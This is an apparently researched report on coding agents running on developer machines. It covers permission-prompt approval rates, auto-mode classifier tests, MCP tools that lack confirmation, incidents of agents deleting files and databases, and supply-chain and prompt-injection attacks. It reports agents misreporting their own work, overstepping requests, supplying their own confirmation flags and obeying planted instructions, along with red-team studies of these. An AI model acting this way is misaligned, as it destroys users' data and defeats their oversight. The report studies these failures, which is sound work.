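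A pull request also gives little indication of how much work an agent did to produce it. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that Copilot's cloud agent opened between August and November 2025. In 58% of them, nobody asked the agent for further work after its first run. In the rest, a developer tagged the agent in at least one comment, and each round of comments started another run. These later runs were shorter. The first had about 21 fewer rounds of reasoning and action than the original run and took about eight minutes less.

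### Why the ratios don't scale up to all of GitHub

Multiplying SWE-chat's ratios by GitHub's count of pull requests that agents started would not give a usable estimate of total calls. The result would be in the billions, but the ratios are 110 calls per session and 36 per checkpoint, and neither unit is equivalent to a pull request.

Sessions, commits and pull requests don't match up one to one. One session can lead to several commits, several sessions can contribute to the same commit, and a pull request can contain any number of commits. Baumann and colleagues could clearly link sessions to committed lines in only 47.7% of cases. Sohail and colleagues found developers who assigned the same issue to Copilot several times and got a new pull request each time.

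Much of what agents do on a laptop never leads to a pull request that GitHub would credit to an agent. In a quarter of SWE-chat sessions, people wrote all of the committed code themselves, while the agent explained code, looked for bugs or ran git commands. Requests to understand existing code were the most common specific type of prompt, at 18.2%. An agent can make dozens of tool calls to answer such a request without changing a file.

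The calculation would also include work done off developer machines, because GitHub's total covers pull requests from cloud agents, whose commands run on a vendor's servers. A company worried about its laptops would have to subtract those pull requests first, but the studies here don't show what share of agent-started pull requests came from local agents.

Applying the method to the census of 180 million repositories gives 11.5 million tool calls a month (320,000 commits times 36 calls per commit). Microsoft recorded 774.7 million in a single week, from a sample of US users of one vendor's agent. The estimate is too low by a factor of hundreds, mainly because the census leaves out private code and unlabelled commits. An estimate based on GitHub's pull-request count could be just as far off, in either direction.

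### The numbers that are missing

None of these studies gives an industry-wide count of the commands agents run or the packages they install on developer machines. The closest thing to a minimum is Microsoft's 774.7 million tool calls in one week, which includes file reads and edits as well as commands. In a later report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic states that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but estimating commands from those hours would require knowing how many the agent runs per hour.

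Records from package registries and security software would measure something different. A download count from a registry such as npm shows that a computer requested a package but, on its own, doesn't show whether a person or an agent started the install. The Sophos figures from June 2026 do tie commands to agents, but they cover only activity that the company's rules blocked. They would omit harmless installs and harmful ones that no rule recognised.

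Two datasets in the table, AgentLogs and SWE-chat, keep the text of each command. AgentLogs covers cloud agents, so only SWE-chat could show how often agents install packages on developers' own machines, and only for volunteers with public projects. Microsoft did not collect tool arguments, to protect its users, and Zhu and colleagues removed them before releasing their data. A command can contain a customer's name, a server address or a password, so vendors have good reason not to store or publish the full text. They could still publish totals by type, such as installs or network requests per thousand sessions, without revealing what any one user ran.

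## Do people check commands before approving them?

Most people don't check closely, judging by an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Only 143 of its 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt. Usage data shows that developers approve nearly every prompt and often turn prompts off, but it can't show whether they read the commands first. Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the results because it promotes auto mode as the replacement for manual approval.

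### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier post on how it built auto mode gave 93%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high means many users click "yes" by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't establish that. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 prompts contain a dangerous command. A perfect checker refuses those 30 and approves the other 970, which is 97%. A user who approves all 30 dangerous commands and refuses 30 harmless ones, perhaps because they would rather do those steps another way, also approves 97%. In general:

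Share refused = (dangerous share × how often the user refuses dangerous commands) + (harmless share × how often the user refuses harmless ones)

Anthropic's usage figure is only a total, 3%. Judging how careful users are would also require knowing how many prompts were dangerous and which ones people refused.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more carefully. That is plausible, since a plan describes the whole task in ordinary language and comes up less often. But a user may also reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, even if it is safe, so the gap reflects both how carefully users check and how often each kind of proposal needs changing.

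### The planted-command experiment

Testing directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts requires a prompt that the experimenter knows is dangerous. Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

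Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that testers approved 800 commands that auto mode blocked, while auto mode allowed 6 that testers refused. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
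| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, each rate has a sampling error of only about two percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap. Adding the testers to auto mode would also have helped very little. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both auto mode and a tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

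The result also suggests that the 3% of prompts users refuse in practice are probably not mainly for dangerous commands. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and never refused a harmless one, 22% of all prompts would have to be for dangerous commands to reach 3%. Anthropic believes most prompts are for safe, routine commands, so many refusals probably have other causes.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. Some of the decline could instead reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who approve everything quickly may see more prompts in a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the planted command appeared.

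The study has other limits. Anthropic makes the product that came out ahead, and it published the results in a product announcement. The announcement didn't include the list of commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, whereas someone whose own files or company database were at risk might read more carefully. But the testers may also have been more alert than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

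The design may also have favoured the classifier. Auto mode compares each action with what the user asked for, so a command planted in an unrelated task is probably easy to catch. An agent's real mistakes tend to arise from the task and look more reasonable.

Anthropic doesn't report how often testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4%.

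These problems could change the size of the gap, but they would have to be very large to close it. Developers who caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers would still have caught only about 41% of them, less than half of auto mode's rate. The experiment is weaker evidence about reviewers who deliberately read every command, because it measured how people ordinarily respond to prompts.

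### Prompts that users turn off

Many commands run without an approval prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without approval, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, such as Python or Node, to run anything. The effect is nearly the same, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule lets the agent run nearly anything; otherwise, about half do.

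Users also have quicker ways to avoid prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used bypassPermissions, a mode that turns off almost all permission checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions.

Experienced users skip prompts more often. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of them, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Because the study included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip prompts from the beginning, so the increase may not show how much one person's habits change.

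Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The Decoder interprets the same data less favourably in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writing in a subheading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

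The reasons for interrupting have little to do with dangerous commands. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Interrupting can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it is unlikely to stop a command that deletes a folder in under a second.

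UpGuard, a cybersecurity and risk-management company, looked for the same habits in public code. UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 copies of `settings.local.json`, the file in which Claude Code stores one user's permission rules for one project, from public GitHub repositories. It counted the commands that the files allowed without a prompt:

| Command allowed with any arguments | Share of files | What it can do |
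|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files, and start any other command through its `-exec` option |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files and folders |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download a script or upload local data |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send code to a shared repository |
| `python` or `python3` | 14.5% | Run any Python script |
| `node` | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

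Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that denied anything. UpGuard suggests that the way users create rules is partly responsible. When someone keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to remember the permission, and the rule has to be broad enough to cover the next variation. A person who wanted to allow one harmless Python script can end up allowing every Python script.

UpGuard's counts don't support its press release headline, which claims that one in five developers give coding tools "unrestricted workstation access". About a fifth of the files in its sample allow `rm`, `curl` or `git push`, and each of these rules covers only one command. One person can also have a file in every project, so the number of files isn't the number of developers. The sample is unusual too, because programmers normally keep these files out of git, and those who publish them may be less careful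 than others. Anthropic's data on its own users is better evidence of how common broad rules are, and it also suggests that they are common.

### Tools that never ask

Some actions run without a prompt even when the user hasn't turned anything off. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) examined destructive tools that agents reach through MCP servers, meaning those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

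Either the MCP server or the host (the application the user works in, such as VS Code) could ask the user for approval before a tool call runs. The MCP specification says a human should be able to deny tool calls but doesn't require either program to enforce this.

The researchers examined how tools in 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry handled confirmation. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). For another 8.9%, the model can supply the confirmation itself, for example by adding `confirm=true` to its request. In one check, a model did this on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked and without consulting the user. Fewer than 1% of the tools prompt a person to confirm, and some of those run anyway if the host can't display the prompt.

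Whether the user is asked for approval therefore usually depends on the host. Yao and colleagues traced the default settings of 41 open-source hosts and found no approval step in 32 of them, including all 16 toolkits for building agents, most of which leave it to the developer to add approval. Six of the 11 command-line agents and code editors, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, ask before ordinary MCP calls. Codex decides based on each tool's labels, Qwen Code uses a classifier, and OpenCode, Cline and Kilo Code don't ask.

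Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 open-source applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the share to 47.5%, although the researchers had to rely on documentation for those products.

Without human approval, it is much harder to stop a model's mistakes or instructions planted by an attacker. Researchers asked five low-cost models to delete one note from a list that also contained a planted instruction to delete another. Four of the models deleted the second note in 479 of their 960 combined runs, and the fifth never did.

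Hosts could close most of the gap, reducing the unapproved share to 5.4%, by asking users about every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. But users would then see a prompt in 82.6% of pairs where the tool looked destructive and wasn't, up from 32.5%. Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command after 50 prompts, so the extra prompts could undo some of the benefit.

The study measures software defaults, and each pairing counts equally regardless of how many people use it. AI models did most of the labelling, although two human annotators agreed with the confirmation category for 58 of the 60 tools they checked. The researchers counted only whether a prompt exists, so a tool that prompts the user counts as approved even if the user never reads the prompt.

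### How well auto mode works outside the experiment

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval using real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

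These percentages are difficult to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each mode led to a flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 1,000 manual and 3,000 auto mode sessions were flagged. The reported rates would then mean 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode, reversing the comparison. Auto mode sessions could be flagged much more often because they may run longer and contain more actions to flag. If the safety systems also flag attempts that the classifier has already blocked, those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage.

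Users also chose which mode to work in. Auto mode was still a research preview in May and June, and some people avoid it when mistakes would be serious. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode for work on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more of the riskier work, even if manual approval is just as safe as auto mode.

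Using a model as the grader could add a bias in the same direction. In its earlier test of auto mode, Anthropic found that when the classifier made a mistake, it had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch. The grader in the newer study also had to decide whether a user had asked for an action. If it made the same error, it left some of auto mode's misses out of the count.

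That earlier test used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The classifier has changed since then, but these cases remain useful because they were actual mistakes by an agent. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate.

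Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the examples Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its Auto-review setting. But the attacks also succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average in bypassPermissions, or in about two of 2,160 attempts. Claude's good result therefore came almost entirely from the models, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch.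 OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, so the comparison with Codex may be out of date.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan, and a later update to the post announced general availability on 10 July. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, except for people who had pinned another default. Enterprise customers and users of Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock still had to opt in. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change.

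The new default gives users fewer reasons to look at what the agent is doing. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, but people who chose the mode may already have been more productive.

Refusals by the classifier are also hard to interpret. Gusto found at least one refusal in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May, which Vorwerck calls evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's earlier test, about 10% of sessions with 25 tool calls would contain a refusal even if the agent never tried anything dangerous. The refusals Gusto found could therefore be mostly correct or mostly mistakes.

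Some customers in the article still check certain kinds of work themselves. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all the code he writes but switches back when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, so he can approve each review before it goes out. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Auto mode is probably safer for people who used to approve every command without reading it, but people who read each one carefully may lose some protection.

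On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers the following week. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the change reached their organisations. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, a blog post of 23 November, reported that auto mode was now the default on every Claude Code plan, which would include Enterprise. Administrators can still turn it off entirely. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, organisations with its HIPAA configuration, named after the US health-privacy law, start terminal and VS Code sessions in Manual mode unless a setting changes it.

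## What damage do agents cause by mistake?

Most mistakes by coding agents waste developers' time and try their patience, but a few permanently destroy data. A study of 20,574 real sessions recorded 16,118 mistakes. About one in twelve did damage that was easy to repair, and 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. The best accounts of the worst cases come from people who lost whole folders or drives and described it publicly.

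### Mistakes in 20,574 recorded sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of public logs covering 1,639 repositories. The first contains 14,789 sessions saved by SpecStory, a tool that stores chats with coding agents as text files inside the project. Some developers commit these files to public GitHub repositories, and the researchers collected the ones they could find on 30 April 2026. The second contains 5,785 sessions from the volunteers behind SWE-chat. About 59% of all sessions took place in code editors and the rest on the command line.

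Because the logs record conversations, the researchers counted a mistake only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible mistakes, then checked in a second pass whether the conversation supported each one. It kept 16,118 of 29,896. Two people reviewed 200 of the ones it kept and judged 93% genuine.

The model also sorted the mistakes by type. Some had more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

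| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule the developer had stated | 38.3% | Turning a one-column database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Building an endless scroll instead of separate pages |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | Claiming that a deployment succeeded when it had failed |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Adding a test that expects the wrong year |
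| Misdiagnosing the problem | 11.6% | Blaming a cache for errors in the source files |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Changing a document's layout in reply to a question about it |
| Running a malformed command | 2.9% | Using Bash syntax in PowerShell |

In 90.5% of cases, the developer lost only effort and trust. Mistakes damaged code or systems in 1,372 cases, and about three-quarters of those affected only the code or the task at hand. The remaining 332, or 2% of all mistakes, had wider effects. In some, the agent put the wrong page on a live website or committed work to the wrong branch. In 49, the damage reached systems outside the project.

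External systems accounted for 7.8% of the damage done by command-line agents, compared with 1.6% for agents in editors. Tang and colleagues suggest that command-line agents more often deploy software, manage branches and call outside services. The agents and tasks also differed between the two groups, so the interface may not be the cause.

The severity ratings are the weakest part of the study. Two human experts gave the same rating in only 71% of the cases they both checked, and the model matched their agreed rating in 64%. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. That share is low, but it could mean many more than 11 cases.

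The researchers counted only mistakes that developers objected to, so the study leaves out any they didn't notice. Of the 1,504 mistakes with a fix in the log, the agent corrected 3% unprompted and 91.5% after the developer complained. In the rest, the developer took over. Tang and colleagues warn that this kind of supervision will be harder to keep up as agents work for longer on their own. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for supervision, since more than a fifth of the mistakes involved misreporting.

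Harm that nobody noticed is missing from the data. The second pass discarded about 2,060 candidates that described an agent doing something the developer hadn't requested and didn't object to. Some of these actions were probably welcome, and others may have gone unnoticed.

The study is also a poor guide to company work. The developers it covers had all published their logs, and a developer who had just lost a customer's data would have good reason not to. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample underrepresents private projects and internal company use. Agents at companies can often damage more, such as customer databases and production servers, but companies are also more likely to have backups and restricted accounts. Their rate of serious damage could therefore be higher or lower than the study's.

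### How agents came to delete the wrong files

In July 2026, developers reported that Codex had deleted their files while running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, investigated "a handful of reports" and said publicly that the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full access without a sandbox or Auto-review (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the model had tried to change `$HOME` to set up a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

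`$HOME` is a variable that holds the path to the user's home folder. A test can point it at an empty folder to protect the user's real settings, then delete that folder afterwards. But the change applies only in that shell and in programs started from it. If the cleanup runs in a separately started shell, `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the real home folder. Sottiaux didn't give the exact commands, so this is only one way the mistake could have happened.

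Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes the rest of his statement, in which he said OpenAI did not want this behaviour even in full access and that it happened "extremely rarely". He promised new instructions for the model, more safeguards in the program, and efforts to steer users towards safer permission modes. He did not say how much the affected users had lost or recovered.

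The `$HOME` mistake may be only part of the problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, had warned that the model could look for a workaround and take destructive actions instead of asking the user, especially when its instructions told it to be persistent. Techzine also reports that developers saw the model delete entire production databases. Deleting a home folder would explain this only if the database's files were stored there.

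Some users give Codex full access because the sandbox gets in the way. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported losing about 240 GB after enabling full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. OpenAI also lets users approve individual commands to run outside the sandbox when they fail inside it, which would have exposed the machine less. Another user in the thread had asked an earlier model, GPT-5.4, to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, and it deleted 700 GB from across the C: drive. That user had to repair the operating system and hoped to salvage the rest with recovery software. They did not say which permission mode was on.

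Deletions also happen when permission checks are on. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) describes Mike Wolak's October 2025 GitHub report that Claude Code had run a delete command from the top of his file system and removed every file he owned. He had not used the option that skips permission checks. Docker says this happened because the checks did not detect which folders the command would reach. Docker sells a sandbox, so it has an interest in that explanation.

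Developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB in August 2026 when Claude tested a safeguard against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He had asked Claude for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and delete that folder when the agent finished. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home folder, and the script correctly identified the folder as dangerous. But the test's cleanup step reused the variable that held the home folder's path, so it deleted the home folder.

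Guillemot stopped the deletion partway through. He recovered most of his data from sources including git, the package manager nix and the agents' session logs, but he had no daily backup. Before the test, Claude Code had automatically switched from Claude Fable to the less capable Opus 4.8 for safety reasons, and Tom's Hardware suspects this contributed to the error. A single run can't show whether Fable would have caught it. Tom's Hardware does not report which permission mode Claude Code was using.

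In a September 2026 case, Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a user's working files in under two minutes, though he had explicitly told it to leave the original files alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he had asked it to copy some software for analysing stock-options data, then repair and test the copies. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last required replacing an old test folder that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. The agent followed the junctions while clearing the folder, and so deleted files outside it.

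The agent immediately told the user that it had broken something. His post about the incident is no longer on Reddit, and TechRadar does not mention the permission mode or any recovered files.

Guillemot and the September user both lost files during cleanup, a step that neither would have thought of as the task. Wording the request carefully helps little here, because the agent was following the request when it deleted the wrong thing. A permission prompt might not have helped much either, because a command that deletes a test folder looks routine unless the user knows what its variables and junctions point to.

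### What version control can restore

An action can be undone if a copy of the earlier state survives somewhere the action didn't reach. For code, that copy is usually in git. Each commit saves the project's tracked files in a hidden `.git` folder, so a programmer can restore a badly edited file with one command. Git has no copy of files the programmer never added to it, or of the contents of databases and other services.

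| Loss | What git still has | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| A bad edit to a committed file | The last committed version | Usually nothing else is necessary |
| Work since the last commit | Usually nothing | The editor's history, or the copies Claude Code saves before its own edits |
| A deleted file that git never tracked | Nothing | A backup, or sometimes recovery software |
| A deleted `.git` folder | Nothing on that machine | A copy on a server, up to the last push |
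| A dropped database table | At most, the code that creates an empty table | A database backup |
| A leaked key | Nothing that stops others using it | Replacing the key |

Untracked files include most `.env` files, large datasets and personal documents. In December 2025, Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` on a user's Mac, where `~/` stands for the home folder. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation Claude gave after reading the log. According to Docker, the user had asked it to clean up packages in an old repository. The drive had already cleared the space the deleted files occupied, so recovery software could not restore them.

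The `.git` folder is also vulnerable, because it sits on the same disk as the project. In the September case, the agent deleted the part of `.git` that stores file contents. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. A copy on GitHub would have survived, as long as the user had pushed recent work and the agent hadn't also deleted or overwritten it there.

Reverting code doesn't restore deleted data, as a case in the study by Tang and colleagues shows. A developer asked an agent for help with passwordless login for a service that stored its users' accounts in a "user pool" on Amazon's cloud. The agent edited the Terraform files that describe the pool. Terraform changes cloud systems to match these files, but it can make some changes only by deleting the old resource and creating a new one. According to the developer, this replacement destroyed existing user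 data, and a later edit by the agent would have deleted the pool again. Reverting the code restored only the description of the pool, and the developer had to repair the rest by hand. Tang and colleagues don't report the permission mode or who ran the command that applied the first change.

After a leak, the owner still has the data, but someone else has a copy. Removing a key from the latest version of a file leaves it in git's history, and deleting the history doesn't remove copies that other people have made, so the owner has to replace the key. Docker cites figures from the security company GitGuardian, which found leaked secrets in about 3.2% of AI-assisted commits in public repositories, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. This doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, because people who use AI may work on different kinds of projects.

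Some leaked data can't be replaced. Willison's *257 posts tagged “coding-agents”* describes how xAI's command-line agent uploaded whole folders to the company's cloud storage in July 2026. One user reported that it had uploaded their SSH keys, password database, documents and photos. The program was designed to do this, so it wasn't a model's mistake, though many users clearly hadn't expected it. xAI disabled the feature, and Elon Musk, the company's owner, promised to delete the data. The user could replace the SSH keys and passwords but had to rely on that promise for the photos and documents.

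Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on what the user set up beforehand. Docker describes how an investor, Nick Davidov, asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general office work, to tidy a desktop. The agent deleted 15 years of family photos. Davidov recovered them only because they were in Apple's iCloud, which keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he noticed the loss in time.

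### Why incident lists can't give a rate

Docker counts at least ten publicly documented incidents involving six AI coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026. Estimating how often agents cause serious damage from such a list would require two more numbers:

Public incidents = sessions × share of sessions with serious damage × share of those that become public

The ten incidents could reflect very different rates of serious loss, depending on what share of losses becomes public. Suppose they came from ten million sessions. If one serious loss in ten becomes public, there were 100 losses, or one per 100,000 sessions; if only one in a thousand does, there were 10,000, or one per 1,000 sessions. The real number of sessions is also unknown, but it must be much larger than ten million, since Microsoft recorded 13.5 million Copilot sessions in a single week.

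Small losses are the least likely to become public, because someone who loses an afternoon's notes will probably just rewrite them. A large loss gives people a reason to post. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, for example, lasertiger put the cost of a Codex mistake at more than $10,000. Tang and colleagues' logs also leave out mistakes that developers quietly fixed themselves.

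Companies have more reason to keep their losses private. In December 2025, Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was involved in a 13-hour outage of a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. According to Docker, this became public only two months later, when the Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter. The sources said Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the whole environment.

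Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which gave the engineer's account the wrong permissions, and called AI's involvement "a coincidence". It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same outage. Narrower permissions would have prevented it either way. But an engineer fixing a small bug would be less likely to choose to delete the environment, so whether the outage counts as an agent's mistake depends on whether the permissions or the agent's choice matters more.

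Incident lists also differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a single entry in its incident monitor, with text AI-generated from press coverage. It covers several developers' losses, so counting entries gives a lower total than counting affected users.

Trends in these lists are also hard to interpret. Docker cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute that found nearly 700 cases of AI models deceiving users, evading safeguards or ignoring instructions, with about a fivefold rise between October 2025 and March 2026. Cases could rise because more people use agents or post about them, even if each session became safer. Tang and colleagues counted messages as well as mistakes, and found that mistakes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026.

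Their study is also the only one of these sources with a known number of sessions. It found 11 hard-to-reverse mistakes in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 1,000 to one in 3,700, allowing for chance alone. At one in 1,900, the Copilot sessions from Microsoft's single week would include about 7,000 such mistakes. The two groups of users and their agents differ too much for this to be a usable estimate, but it shows how a mistake can be "extremely rare" and still affect thousands of people.

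Vendors could estimate the real rate much more closely, because they know how many sessions they run, and some keep logs that would record a deleted home folder even if the user never complained. Sottiaux gave neither a session count nor a rate. When Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode, it reported harm only as a share of sessions its safety systems had already flagged.

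## How do attackers use coding agents to reach developer machines?

Attackers mainly use packages that run code during installation and text that an agent mistakes for instructions. The largest documented attacks of 2025 and 2026 relied on packages, and most would have done nearly as much damage on machines without an agent. Planted text needs an agent to act on it, which often happens in tests, and in October 2026 a security company reported finding a file containing such text on a customer's computer.

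### Two routes, and one in between

Whoever controls a package's install script can read the files of the person who installs it. Attackers get their packages onto machines by stealing a maintainer's publishing credentials and releasing a malicious version under the real name, registering a name that resembles a popular one, or getting a project's files to point to a package server they run. A coding agent may pick the package name and run the install command, though these attacks also work without one.

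Attackers can use any text an agent reads, such as instruction files, READMEs, web pages and tool results. Many users also download skills, which are written instructions that teach an agent a task. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 public skills. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

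Project settings fall between the two routes. A hook in a repository's settings file is text too, but the agent's program runs the hook's command directly when a session starts, without any output from the model. Fogel (2026) argues in *Your agents answer to Hades* that hooks and prompt injection therefore need different controls. His employer, Pillar Security, sells protection for coding agents.

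### Tampered setup instructions

Programmers often ask an agent to set up a project they have just cloned. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested what happens when an attacker has tampered with the project's setup instructions. They built small, working Python projects and planted a different attack in each, usually in the README, the package list or a build file. They gave every agent the same request to read the files, install the packages and check that the project worked, with no mention of security.

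The researchers tested Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex and Cursor with seven models, in nine combinations. Each combination faced most attacks ten times, and 30 times where the test covered ten different packages. A run counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything. Adding up the nine combinations gives these totals:

| What the attacker planted | Runs that caught it |
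|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package name in the README | 268 of 270 |
| A misspelling in the project's package list | 270 of 270 |
| A plausible variant of a name, such as one without its hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| A misspelling with an innocent explanation | 234 of 270 |
| A private package server that also supplies a poisoned copy of a public package | 55 of 90 |
| An untrusted package server on the internet | 30 of 90 |
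| An untrusted package server on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| A server address inside the package list | 25 of 90 |
| A build file that changes where packages come from | 30 of 90 |
| An old version with a known security flaw | 0 of 270 |
| An error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 |

Agents were good at spotting misspelled package names but poor at spotting wrong package sources. Bagmar and Saraf hypothesize that models have seen many security warnings about misspelled packages, whereas an unfamiliar server address looks normal because companies routinely use their own package servers. Even so, when one package list contained 377 misspelled names, some combinations caught the attack every time and others never did.

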